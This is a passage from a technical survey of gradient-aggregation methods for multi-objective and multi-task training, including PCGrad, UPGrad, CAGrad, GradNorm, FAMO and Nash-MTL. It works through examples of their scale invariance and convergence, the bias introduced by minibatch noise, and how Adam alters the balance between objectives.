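Minimum-norm rules give the same direction with or without the copy, because repeating a gradient doesn't change the set of weighted averages. IMTL-G's published formula fails here because it requires inverting a singular matrix, but the equal-projection condition also gives 63.4 degrees.

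Nash-MTL gives the third objective a weight of 1.79 and each copy a weight of 1.02. The copies' combined weight is still larger, so the direction turns towards them, but the third objective's weight would grow without limit as its rate of improvement approached zero. With ten copies instead of two, Nash-MTL points at 43.0 degrees and the third objective still improves, at the rate 0.11. The sum of normalised gradients would point at 4.9 degrees and harm the third objective much more than it does with two copies.

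A minimum-norm rule ignores duplicate objectives. This is right when someone has entered one task twice, but the rule would also count a thousand people who agreed with each other as one. Nash-MTL gives some influence to the number of people who share an objective, while still requiring that no one is made worse off to first order. This requirement lets a single objector veto any change when the group reaches a Pareto optimal point that is good for the objector and bad for everyone else.

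A designer who knows what the copies represent can build that knowledge into the criterion. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses a version of Nash bargaining, due to Ehud Kalai, that maximises $\sum_i p_i \log(g_i \cdot d)$ for chosen positive weights $p_i$ that sum to one. Setting these to $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$ splits one agent's weight between the two copies, as the budgets in Zhao's version do, and returns the direction to 63.4 degrees. Unlike weights on the losses, these weights keep their meaning when an objective's units change.

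### Invariances and guarantees

Quinton and Rey argue against scale invariance. They want each gradient to contribute in proportion to its length, as in ordinary gradient descent, so that a small gradient can neither dominate the update nor make it vanish. They call this property "linear under scaling". The plain sum has it, but MGDA, IMTL-G and Nash-MTL don't. Only a rule whose update is always zero can have both this property and scale invariance. Choosing between the two depends on the question raised earlier, whether the gradients' lengths carry information, and comparing algorithms can't settle that.

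All of these rules use inner products between gradients, so they depend on the units of the parameters. Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks, in effect changes those units by dividing each parameter's update by its recent typical size. *MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a step that would have improved an objective harm it instead.

The table therefore describes each rule's direction before an optimiser changes it. "Harm" means a first-order increase in any objective, and the rates are for $\gamma$. An asterisk marks a method whose direction is a weighted average of the gradients only after rescaling.

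| Rule | Direction independent of objectives' units | Never harms an objective | Direction unaffected by an exact copy | Proven rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | No | No | No | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Sum of normalised gradients | Yes | Only with two objectives | No | $1/\sqrt{T}$ with two objectives* |
| MGDA | No | Yes | Yes | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Equiangular method | Yes | Yes | Yes | $1/\sqrt{T}$* |
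| IMTL-G as published | Only up to sign | No | Formula undefined | None |
| Nash-MTL | Yes | Yes | No | $1/\sqrt{T}$* |
| FairGrad, $\alpha = 2$ | No | Yes | No | $1/\sqrt{T}$* |

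## Removing conflicts, learning weights and setting priorities

The fairness criteria above compute new weights at every step from the gradients alone. Other methods edit the gradients to remove conflicts, learn the weights during training, or rank one objective above the rest. To compare them, consider the earlier example of two agents in the plane whose costs are the squared distances to $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$. Training starts at $(4, 3)$, where the costs are 25 and 9. The plain sum leads to $(2, 0)$ and the sum of normalised gradients to $(3, 0)$.

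### Projecting conflicts away

Yu and colleagues propose PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Whenever $g_i \cdot g_j < 0$, it removes from $g_i$ the part that points against $g_j$:

$$g_i \;\leftarrow\; g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j .$$

It does this for each gradient against all the others, in random order, and adds the results.

In the running example, $g_1 = (10, 0)$ becomes $(6.4, 4.8)$, perpendicular to $g_2$, and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(0, 0.8)$, perpendicular to $g_1$. Their sum is $(6.4, 5.6)$, at 41.2 degrees from $g_1$. The objectives improve at rates of 64 and 0.64, compared with 100 and 1 if each were trained alone. When two gradients conflict at an angle $\theta$, each objective always keeps a fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of the rate it would have alone.

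PCGrad removes the conflict but not the difference in scale. Multiplying objective 1 by 100 turns the update direction to 36.9 degrees, where objective 2 barely improves. With two objectives, a small PCGrad step, like a small MGDA step, harms neither one, whatever their units.

This protection can fail with three objectives, because a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Hu and colleagues give the example of

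$$(1,\ 1.73,\ 0.1), \qquad (-2,\ 0,\ 0.1), \qquad (1,\ -1.73,\ 0.1).$$

Projecting in the order listed and adding the results gives about $(0, -0.85, 0.67)$, which worsens the first objective. The plain sum and the sum of normalised gradients both point along $(0, 0, 1)$ and improve all three. Hu and colleagues suggest repeating the projections until no conflict remains, but the result still depends on their order.

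For two convex objectives, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. They also give conditions under which one PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as a plain gradient step. One condition is that the step size is at least $2/\ell$, where $\ell$ is a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step. On a quadratic loss, a plain step that long doesn't lower the total loss. The theorem thus covers cases where the plain step is already too long, and little follows from it about well-chosen step sizes.

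Quinton and Rey fix the problem with three or more objectives in a method called UPGrad. It replaces each gradient with the closest direction that conflicts with no gradient, in other words the closest point of the dual cone, and averages the results:

$$d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i P(g_i).$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the cone and $m$ is the number of objectives. The cone is convex, so the average lies in it and harms no objective. With two objectives, UPGrad has the same direction as PCGrad. A weighted sum with any positive weights can replace the average and still harm no objective.

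Multiplying an objective by 100 multiplies its term in UPGrad's average by 100 and leaves the other terms unchanged. Quinton and Rey want this property, which they call "linear under scaling". Unlike MGDA, UPGrad keeps improving the other objectives when one gradient is zero. For smooth convex objectives, Quinton and Rey prove that it converges to the Pareto front, provided the front is closed and bounded and the weights on the gradients stay bounded.

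The UPGrad experiments treat every training image as a separate objective, with 32 images per batch and only 1,024 training images. On photographs of house numbers, UPGrad reached an accuracy of 69.7%, the plain average 69.6% and PCGrad 49.1%. On satellite images, UPGrad reached 73.0% and the plain average 68.5%, but on the other five datasets the two were within half a percentage point. PCGrad did much worse than UPGrad on five of the six datasets, so its single pass of projections is a poor choice when there are many objectives.

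Both methods need every objective's gradient. But the weights in UPGrad depend only on the inner products between gradients, which Quinton and Rey compute layer by layer without storing all the gradients at once. This reduced memory use by 87% to 93% in their experiments. UPGrad suits objectives whose relative scale is meaningful but which should not get worse during optimisation.

### Staying close to the average gradient

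In some projects the average loss really is the goal, and conflicts matter only because they slow training down. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, designed CAGrad for this case. It looks for the direction with the best worst-case improvement within a ball around the average gradient $g_0$:

$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i \cdot d \qquad \text{subject to } \lVert d - g_0 \rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert .$$

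With $c = 0$ this is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as $c$ grows the direction approaches that of MGDA.

In the running example, the average gradient is $(4.7, 0.4)$ and objective 2 changes at the rate $-2.5$. With $c = 0.5$, CAGrad shifts the average as far as it can along $g_2$, to $(3.28, 2.29)$. Objective 2 still gets worse, at the rate $-0.14$, but it improves once $c$ exceeds 0.53. For two objectives whose gradients are at an angle $\theta$, setting $c$ to at least $-\cos\theta$, here 0.6, ensures that neither gets worse, whatever their scales.

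When $c < 1$, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss $L_0$. Squaring the constraint and rearranging gives

$$g_0 \cdot d - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c^2)\,\lVert g_0 \rVert^2 .$$

If the gradient of $L_0$ changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance and the step size $\alpha$ is at most $1/H$, each step lowers $L_0$ by at least $\alpha$ times the left-hand side. The average loss therefore keeps falling until $g_0$ is zero. The proof does not use the max-min part, and Hu and colleagues point out that the guarantee comes entirely from the ball. The guarantee no longer holds for $c \ge 1$, but the direction then does not conflict with any gradient, and they prove the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate towards Pareto stationarity.

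CAGrad stops where the plain sum does, so an objective's scale affects where it stops. Multiplying agent 1's cost by 100 moves the stopping point from $(2, 0)$ to $(0.04, 0)$. CAGrad is a good choice only after someone has chosen the weights in the average.

CAGrad normally computes a separate gradient for each task. To reduce this computation, Liu and colleagues compute separate gradients for only a random subset of tasks and treat the rest as one combined task. The convergence guarantee still holds because the update is restricted to the same ball around the average gradient.

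### Learning the weights during training

Two methods from 2017 adjust the weights on the losses as training proceeds. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017) treats each task's error as random noise of unknown size $\sigma_i$, and learns the sizes together with the network by minimising

$$\sum_i \left( \frac{L_i}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i \right).$$

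A noisy task gets a large $\sigma_i$ and so a small weight. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the logarithm stops the optimiser from lowering the total by making every $\sigma_i$ huge.

For a fixed network, the best choice is $\sigma_i^2 = L_i$. Substituting this back gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log L_i$ plus a constant, so the method in effect divides each gradient by the current loss. Multiplying a loss by 100 adds a constant to its logarithm, so the update doesn't change. The method needs little more computation than ordinary training.

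The weakness of uncertainty weighting is that a loss gains weight without limit as it approaches zero. In the test problem, agent 2 starts closer to its ideal point, so its weight grows faster and the process ends at that point, $(4, 0)$. The growing weights also lengthen the steps, which the 2017 paper counteracts by lowering the learning rate over time. In its street-scene experiment, the final weights were about 23 for labelling pixels, 0.22 for separating individual objects and 1 for depth. Uncertainty weighting is safest when noise keeps every loss well above zero, as its derivation assumes.

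Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, set a target for the length of each weighted gradient instead:

$$\lVert w_i\, g_i \rVert \;\to\; \bar G\, r_i^{\,\alpha}, \qquad r_i = \frac{L_i(t)/L_i(0)}{\text{average of these ratios over all tasks}} ,$$

where $\bar G$ is the average length of the weighted gradients. At each step, the method nudges the weights towards these targets and then rescales them to a fixed total. With $\alpha = 0$ every gradient has the same target, so GradNorm becomes a gradual version of the sum of normalised gradients. A positive $\alpha$ gives longer gradients to tasks whose losses have fallen less.

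Suppose one loss is down to 20% of its starting value and another to 80%. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the second task's target is $4^{1.5} = 8$ times as long as the first's, but with $\alpha = 0.12$ it is only 1.18 times as long. In the running example, a ratio of 8 in favour of objective 2 would give $(1, 0) + 8\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (-3.8, 6.4)$, which makes objective 1 worse. The sum of two normalised gradients is guaranteed to improve both objectives, but this guarantee is lost when $\alpha$ is large.

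GradNorm chooses between Pareto stationary points. In the test problem, any positive $\alpha$ leads to $(2.5, 0)$, where both losses are 25% of their starting values. Multiplying a loss by 100 doesn't move this point, but adding a constant does. If a loss can't get close to zero, the ratio of the loss to its starting value stays high, so GradNorm keeps treating the task as slow even after the task has been learned.

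Chen and colleagues save time by measuring the gradient lengths only on the last layer that the tasks share, so the lengths are equal only on that layer. This added about 5% to training time on a dataset of indoor scenes. On the same dataset, GradNorm lowered the error for labelling objects from 70.1% with equal weights to 67.8%. Fixed weights taken from a GradNorm run gave 67.5%, so on this task most of the benefit came from finding good weights and little from changing them during training.

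In *FAMO*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) aim to lower all losses at the same relative rate without computing every task's gradient. The ideal direction is MGDA's minimum-norm direction for the logarithms of the losses. FAMO takes one step on a weighted sum of these logarithms, measures how much each one fell, and shifts weight towards those that fell least. This avoids solving for the ideal direction at each step, so the time and memory for balancing don't grow with the number of tasks.

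With losses of 8 and 0.5, as before, the ideal direction in the running example is 56.9 degrees from $g_1$. Objective 1 then improves 16 times as fast as objective 2 in original units, which matches the ratio of their losses. The real weights lag behind the ideal ones, so a single step of FAMO can still harm a task.

The table compares the methods on the test problem, assuming very small steps and learned weights that adjust immediately.

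| Rule | Stops at | Stops at if agent 1's cost is multiplied by 100 | Gradient computations per step for $m$ objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 0) | (0.04, 0) | 1 |
| CAGrad, $c < 1$ | (2, 0) | (0.04, 0) | $m$, or fewer with sampling |
| PCGrad and UPGrad | (2.61, 0) | (1.62, 0) | $m$ |
| Sum of normalised gradients | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | $m$ |
| GradNorm, $\alpha > 0$ | (2.5, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 1, plus $m$ for one layer |
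| FAMO | (2.5, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 1 |
| Uncertainty weighting | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 |

FAMO suits problems with dozens of tasks where every loss can approach zero. GradNorm needs more computation but lets the designer choose how strongly to favour slow tasks.

### Newer ways to set the weights

*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still covers both 2017 methods for networks that learn to solve differential equations, where the equation and its boundary conditions give separate losses. It also covers weights based on the neural tangent kernel, an idea that Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NTKMTL*, apply to multi-task learning in general. They argue that loss ratios measure learning speed poorly because tasks have different lowest achievable losses.

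A task's neural tangent kernel is the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs on different inputs. If the kernel changes slowly, the error along each of its eigenvectors shrinks roughly like $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. A task with large eigenvalues therefore learns quickly and can dominate the others. NTKMTL takes the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ for each task and sets

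$$\omega_i = \sqrt{\bar\lambda/\lambda_i}\,,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the average of these eigenvalues.

The square root comes from a proposition that multiplying a task's loss by $\omega_i$ multiplies its kernel by $\omega_i^2$. But for a squared loss, the weight enters the equation for the task's error only once, so equal speeds would require weights proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. The square root reduces a hundredfold difference in speed to a tenfold one. This may still be a sensible compromise, and Qin and colleagues report strong results on benchmarks with 2 to 40 tasks, but the theory doesn't justify the square root in particular.

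In practice, the method splits each batch into several mini-batches and computes gradients on each. With loss gradients and only one mini-batch, the kernel is the number $\lVert g_i \rVert^2$. The weight is then proportional to $1/\lVert g_i \rVert$, which gives the sum of normalised gradients, so multiplying an objective by 100 does not increase its influence. Computing the kernels is slow. A faster version, NTKMTL-SR, computes them from the output of the shared layers and needs only one backward pass through the shared parameters.

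Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Feed m Birds with One Scone*, reduce the cost in another way. Their method, MARIGOLD, treats balancing as a bi-level problem, with one problem nested in another. The inner problem trains the network on a weighted sum of the losses. The outer problem chooses the weights $\lambda$ to give the best result for the worst-off task after a training step:

$$\min_\lambda\ \max_i\ \big( f_i(\mathcal{A}(\lambda, x)) - f_i(x) \big),$$

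where $\mathcal{A}(\lambda, x)$ stands for the parameters after one step of the optimiser with weights $\lambda$. Because the method looks at the losses after a real step, it can take account of an optimiser such as Adam, whereas CAGrad and MGDA rely on a linear approximation.

MARIGOLD decides how to change the task weights by perturbing them slightly in a random direction $u$, taking a trial step and measuring the losses. For $m$ tasks and $d$ parameters, this reduces the time and memory per step from order $md$ to order $d$. However, the estimate is noisy because it multiplies $u$ by the measured loss and by $m/r$, where $r$ is the size of the perturbation. This makes it a long random vector even if the weights don't affect the loss, and the errors average out only over many steps. The criterion also compares losses in their own units, so multiplying an objective by 100 changes the result.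 MARIGOLD makes most sense for large models where $m$ gradients won't fit in memory and the losses already share a scale.

### Chosen weights on normalised gradients

None of these learned weights expresses a view about whose objective matters more. The simplest way to add one is to multiply each normalised gradient by a chosen positive weight:

$$d = \sum_i p_i\, \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert}.$$

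These weights, like those in asymmetric Nash bargaining, don't depend on the objectives' units. The weighted rule needs the same computation as the unweighted one, one gradient per objective. A weight of 2 has the same effect as entering the objective twice, so the weights suit cases where each objective represents a known number of people, or where several copies of an agent should share one agent's influence.

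The weights don't work as shares of the outcome. With two objectives, $p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2$ can be zero only if the weights are equal or a gradient vanishes. In the test problem, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore lead to agent 1's ideal point if the steps shrink. With more agents, compromise is possible, but an agent still gets its ideal point whenever its weight is at least the length of the weighted sum of the others' unit gradients at that point. For three agents with ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 47% of the total weight is enough if the other two agents share the rest equally.

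Unequal weights can also make an objective worse before the rule reaches a Pareto stationary point. If the angle $\theta$ between two gradients is more than 90 degrees, the less important objective gets worse when the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller exceeds $-1/\cos\theta$, which is 1.67 in the running example. Fixed weights on losses in comparable units are a better choice if a slightly higher priority should influence the result without determining it. Asymmetric Nash bargaining is better if no objective should get worse at any step.

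### Putting one objective first

Sometimes one objective is the purpose of training and the others are requirements, such as keeping a network small. Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, propose priority-constrained descent for such cases. Let $u_1$ be the normalised gradient of the primary objective and $u_2, \dots, u_m$ those of the secondary ones. The method finds the direction closest to $u_1$ that gives each secondary objective a minimum rate of improvement $\tau$, a number from 0 to 1:

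$$\min_d\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d - u_1 \rVert^2 \qquad \text{subject to } u_j \cdot d \ge \tau \ \text{ for } j = 2, \dots, m .$$

A step of length one along $u_j$ would achieve a rate of 1, so $\tau$ is a fraction of the best possible progress. The method divides each gradient by a running average of its length, so the normalised gradients have length only approximately one. Multiplying an objective by 100 makes no difference once the running averages have adjusted. Each step requires computing $m$ gradients and solving a small quadratic problem.

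For a single secondary objective, the solution is $u_1$ if that already gives enough progress, and otherwise

$$d = u_1 + (\tau - u_1 \cdot u_2)\, u_2 .$$

The table applies this to the running example, with objective 1 as the primary. The published algorithm rescales $d$ to the length of the primary gradient before each update, so the last two columns give the rates for a direction of length one.

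| $\tau$ | $d$ | Primary rate | Secondary rate | Primary, length one | Secondary, length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.64, 0.48) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.58, 0.56) | 0.58 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | (0.34, 0.88) | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 1 | (0.04, 1.28) | 0.04 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The guaranteed fraction applies to $d$ before rescaling. With $\tau = 1$, the rescaled direction achieves only 78% of the secondary objective's best rate, since achieving all of it would require following $u_2$ exactly. The primary objective has no guaranteed rate, and with $\tau = 1$ it gets worse whenever the angle between the gradients exceeds about 128 degrees. If some weighted average of several secondary objectives' gradients is zero, no direction meets all the requirements, and the algorithm follows the primary gradient alone for that step.

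Varam and AlHajri prove no convergence theorem, and they note that the direction never vanishes when $\tau > 0$ and the objectives have no common stationary point. The method can also favour the secondary objective over the primary one. This happens with the two agents on a line with ideal points 0 and 1 when the first agent's objective is the primary. Between 0 and 1, the normalised gradients are $+1$ and $-1$, so the formula gives $d = -\tau$. Every step there moves towards the second agent's ideal point, and the process ends up hovering around it.

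Priority-constrained descent suits secondary objectives that can be improved with little harm to the primary one. Varam and AlHajri tested it on pruning, where the secondary objective pushes whole groups of parameters to zero so that they can be removed. With 90% of an image classifier's parameters removed, the method kept an accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 73.3% for the full network. A weighted sum reached 27.3%, PCGrad 7.4%, CAGrad 7.3%, FAMO 2.7% and MGDA 1.2%.

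These differences came mainly from scale. The pruning gradient was about 10 to 100 times as long as the accuracy gradient and almost perpendicular to it, so the two hardly conflicted. The weighted sum used weights from 0.1 to 0.9, which can't correct a hundredfold imbalance. When Varam and AlHajri compared their method with pruning methods tuned over a wider range, it did better in some comparisons, and in others the difference was within random variation.

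For perpendicular gradients, the formula reduces to $d = u_1 + \tau u_2$, a sum of normalised gradients with weights 1 and $\tau$. The much simpler weighted rule would therefore probably have done about as well on this problem. The constraint matters only when the gradients conflict or reinforce each other, because it then adjusts the secondary objective's weight to keep that objective's progress at the chosen level.

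## Applying the rule when gradients are noisy

The guarantees so far assume exact gradients, but training a network normally relies on estimates from minibatches, which are small random samples of the training data. At any given point, an objective's minibatch gradients average out to its true gradient, so a plain sum of several objectives' minibatch gradients averages out to the sum of their true gradients. Normalising removes this property, because a minibatch with a long gradient then counts no more than one with a short gradient.

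### The average of normalised gradients

Suppose there is one parameter, and an objective's minibatch gradient is 9 with probability 0.1 and −0.5 with probability 0.9. The true gradient is $0.9 - 0.45 = 0.45$, so the parameter should decrease. Normalising turns these values into $+1$ and $-1$, which average $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. The parameter therefore increases on average, and the objective gets worse however small the steps are.

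*Momentum Improves Normalized SGD* (Cutkosky and Mehta, 2020) gives a similar example at a point where the true gradient is zero. For some $p$ below one half, the minibatch gradient there is $p$ with probability $1-p$ and $p-1$ with probability $p$. The average update should be zero, but the normalised gradients average $1-2p$, so on average the parameter moves away from the point.

With one parameter, the process settles where minibatch gradients are equally likely to be positive or negative. With more parameters, it settles where the geometric median of the minibatch gradients is zero. Each minibatch has the same influence, as each voter does in iterative local voting. Equal influence may be fair to voters, but the objective is an average over the data, so minibatches with larger gradients should count for more.

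Even noise with no preferred direction changes the balance between objectives. If it spreads evenly over many parameters and has typical length $\sigma$, an objective with true gradient $g$ contributes on average about

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \sigma^2}} .$$

The average normalised noisy gradient points in the direction of the true gradient but has a length below one. If two objectives have true gradients of length 1, with noise of length 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second, their average contributions have lengths of about 0.995 and 0.1, so the first has about ten times the influence.

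### Objectives close to their minimum

As an objective approaches its minimum, its true gradient shrinks but the minibatch noise usually doesn't. If the true gradient has length 0.01 and the noise has length 1, the normalised estimate is a unit vector that is almost entirely noise. In a plain sum, this noise would be small next to another objective's gradient of length 10, but normalising makes the two vectors equally long.

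In the training curves, the loss of the nearly finished objective stops falling and fluctuates around a level that depends on the step size. For a round quadratic loss and gradients that are mostly noise, this level is about $\eta\sigma/4$ above the minimum, so halving the step size halves the gap. The other losses also become more erratic, because the noise moves parameters that they share. If the losses fall sharply after the step size is cut, this suggests that noise was keeping them high. If conflict between the objectives were the cause, smaller steps would make little difference.

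A more direct test compares the same objective's gradients on two independent minibatches. Because the noise in the two gradients is independent, their inner product averages to the squared length of the true gradient. If the two estimates are long but nearly perpendicular, they consist mostly of noise.

### Remedies and their price

The table applies several remedies to the example with gradients of 9 and −0.5. A positive average contribution moves the parameter the right way.

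| Change to the rule | Average contribution | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.80 | |
| Average 100 minibatches, then normalise | +0.88 | 100 times the computation per step |
| Divide by the root mean square of recent lengths | +0.16 | Slow to react; one contribution can have length 3.1 |
| Multiply by the average of recent values of $1/\ell$ | +0.82 | Slow to react; one contribution can have length 16 |
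| Never divide by less than 9 | +0.05 | The objective's units matter again |
| Keep a running average of gradients ($\beta = 0.99$), then normalise it | +0.99 | One stored vector per objective; outdated gradients |
| Normalise, then keep a running average | −0.80 | The bias remains |
| Take smaller steps | −0.80 | Slower training; the bias remains |

Using larger batches is the simplest way to reduce the noise, but quadrupling the batch size only halves it. Cutkosky and Mehta note that earlier convergence proofs for normalised gradients required a batch size about as large as the number of training steps. At that batch size, a run of 10,000 steps would need about 100 million example gradients.

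Running averages of the gradient lengths are much cheaper. In priority-constrained descent, the divisor that Varam and AlHajri use is

$$\sqrt{\hat v_i + \varepsilon}, \qquad v_i \leftarrow \beta v_i + (1-\beta)\lVert g_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat v_i$ is $v_i$ corrected for starting at zero. The current minibatch barely affects the divisor, so the bias nearly disappears. It disappears entirely if the divisor uses only earlier minibatches. However, near a minimum the running average measures mostly noise, so the objective still contributes a noisy vector of about full length.

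Setting a minimum value for the divisor deals with that case, because gradients shorter than the minimum then contribute less. In the example, the minimum must exceed 4.5 to correct the sign. Adding a constant $\varepsilon$ to the length works less well, since $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 8. The gradients are usually 0.5 long, so constants this large largely undo the normalisation.

Cutkosky and Mehta instead average the gradients themselves before normalising:

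$$m \leftarrow \beta m + (1-\beta)\,g, \qquad x^{+} = x - \eta\,\frac{m}{\lVert m \rVert} .$$

"Momentum Improves Normalized SGD" shows that, apart from a term for curvature, a step along the normalised running average of gradients, $m$, lowers the objective whenever the error in $m$ is less than one eighth of the true gradient's length. If the previous average has weight $\beta = 0.9$ in each update, $m$ has as little noise as an average of 19 minibatches, and with $\beta = 0.99$, as little as an average of 199. But a larger $\beta$ also gives more weight to old gradients, computed when the parameters were different. With the best compromise, the average gradient length falls like $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ steps, without large batches. This result assumes a single smooth objective that is bounded below and noise with bounded variance. With several objectives, each needs its own running average.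 For ten objectives and a billion shared parameters, these averages take 40 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

The order of normalising and accumulating gradients matters. *Stochastic Normalized Gradient Descent with Momentum for Large-Batch Training* (2020) normalises each minibatch gradient before accumulating it. This keeps the accumulated vector no longer than $1/(1-\beta)$, which helps stability, but it doesn't reduce the bias in the average direction. The method is meant for large batches, where the bias is small.

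Experiments in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) also support long averages. The researchers trained classifiers with normalised steps on 200 examples, either all at once or 20 at a time, and checked whether training found the boundary with the widest margin between classes. With minibatches of 20, a momentum of 0.99 was enough to find it. Training with variance reduction, which corrects each minibatch gradient using extra gradient computations, found it at every batch size and momentum they tried. The experiments had only one objective, so they don't show how noise affects the balance between several.

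### Bias in other multi-objective methods

Most alternatives to the sum of normalised gradients have the same problem, because they compute weights from noisy gradients and then multiply those same gradients by the weights. When the weights and gradients are correlated, the average of their product differs from the product of their averages.

*On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how serious the effect of gradient noise can be. In its example, each of two objectives is the squared distance to one of two equally likely points, which are $(-1, 2)$ and $(-5, -2)$ for the first objective and $(1, 2)$ and $(5, -2)$ for the second. On average, the objectives are squared distances to $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ plus a constant, so both improve as $y$ falls towards zero. Yet at $(0, 0.4)$, MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad all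 increase $y$ on average, which makes both objectives worse.

The sum of normalised gradients fails here too. With exact gradients, it would lower $y$ by $0.26\eta$ per step, but with noisy ones it raises $y$ by $0.42\eta$ on average. It settles at $(0, 1.33)$, the geometric median of the four points.

Zhou and colleagues fix the problem by keeping a running average of the weights, so that the current minibatch hardly affects them. This adds almost no memory or computation, because there is only one weight per objective. They prove the same convergence rates as for a single objective, assuming smooth objectives with bounded gradients, bounded weights, unbiased gradient estimates and steps that shrink like $1/\sqrt{k}$. The nonconvex result also assumes bounded losses. The weights $1/\lVert g_i \rVert$ are unbounded, so the theorem covers normalised gradients only if the weights are rescaled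 to sum to one or capped. The running average must also update more and more slowly, so late in training the weights hardly change and the method is close to a fixed weighted sum.

The fix was tested on images of two overlapping handwritten digits, with one task per digit. The table gives the final losses with MGDA, averaged over three runs.

| Batch size | MGDA, left and right digit | MGDA with averaged weights |
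|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.44 and 0.54 | 0.24 and 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.57 and 0.65 | 0.26 and 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.71 and 0.81 | 0.28 and 0.40 |

The gap grows at small batch sizes, as the theory predicts. On street scenes, averaging the weights raised MGDA's segmentation score from 66.3 to 73.2 but hardly changed PCGrad's, so the size of the problem depends on the method.

*Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (Xiao, Ban and Ji, 2023) uses independent minibatches. MGDA's weights depend on inner products between gradients. If both gradients in a product are estimated from the same minibatch, each squared length is too large, on average, by the variance of the noise. Taking the two estimates from independent minibatches removes this error, and a third minibatch supplies the gradients for the update. The same idea works for normalised gradients, where one minibatch can supply the gradient and another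 the length to divide it by.

To bring the average of $\gamma^2$ below $\epsilon$, the paper's method needs a number of samples proportional to $\epsilon^{-2}$, assuming bounded gradients but not bounded losses. If the average update must also be within about $\epsilon$ of the noise-free direction, the number rises to $\epsilon^{-6}$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 times as many samples, ignoring constant factors. MoCo, an earlier method that keeps a running estimate of each gradient, needs $\epsilon^{-10}$, and its analysis assumes on the order of $m^{10}$ steps for $m$ objectives.

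Their experiments depart from this theory by normalising each task's gradient for stability, which can bring the bias back. In reinforcement learning they also use single samples, because double sampling would require running each episode twice.

### What Adam does to the balance

Adam keeps a running average of the update direction and divides each coordinate by the square root of a running average of that coordinate's squares. This division comes after aggregation, so it changes the balance that the aggregation rule set between objectives.

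In the running example, the normalised gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ add up to $(0.4, 0.8)$, and both objectives improve at the relative rate 0.4. If this direction stays constant, Adam divides its coordinates by 0.4 and 0.8 and moves against $(1, 1)$, which changes the rates to 1 and 0.2. Adam would take the same step with the plain sum, $(9.4, 0.8)$.

Adam can also make an objective worse. If the second normalised gradient is $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the sum is $(0.2, 0.6)$ and both objectives decrease at rate 0.2. Adam again moves against $(1, 1)$, so the second objective's rate of decrease becomes $-0.8 + 0.6 = -0.2$.

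Adam also cancels any factor that multiplies the whole update, once its running averages have adjusted, so the step-size formulas in the convergence theorems then have no effect. Near a Pareto stationary point, the sum of normalised gradients shrinks, but Adam scales it back up.

One way to restore the guarantee for two objectives is to measure gradient lengths in Adam's coordinates. If $a_k$ is Adam's divisor for parameter $k$, define

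$$\ell_i = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{g_{ik}^2}{a_k}}, \qquad x_k^{+} = x_k - \frac{\eta}{a_k}\sum_i \frac{g_{ik}}{\ell_i} .$$

This is the length from equality of power with $a_k$ in place of $q_k$. Each of the two objectives then improves at the relative rate $1 + \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle in the rescaled coordinates. With divisors of 0.2 and 0.6, as in the case where Adam did harm, the two objectives improve at rates of 0.18 and 0.16. Momentum can still break the guarantee, because it adds directions from earlier steps.

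Varam and AlHajri measured how often an optimiser reverses the intended effect on a secondary objective. In their pruning experiments, this happened on 0.2% to 7.7% of steps with Adam and on 47% to 73% with gradient descent plus momentum. The intended improvement per step was very small, so momentum could easily reverse its sign. Frequent reversals don't prove that training has failed, since both optimisers reached similar accuracy at the same level of pruning, though gradient descent took 22 to 66 epochs longer to level off.

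### Metric-aware Adam

The 2026 method MAdam addresses a further problem, which is that Adam's divisor reflects past weights as well as past gradients. When an aggregation rule changes its weights, the divisor takes time to catch up. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average $F_{ij}$ of the coordinate-by-coordinate product of each pair of gradients, and combine these averages using the current weights:

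$$C = \sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \lambda_j F_{ij} .$$

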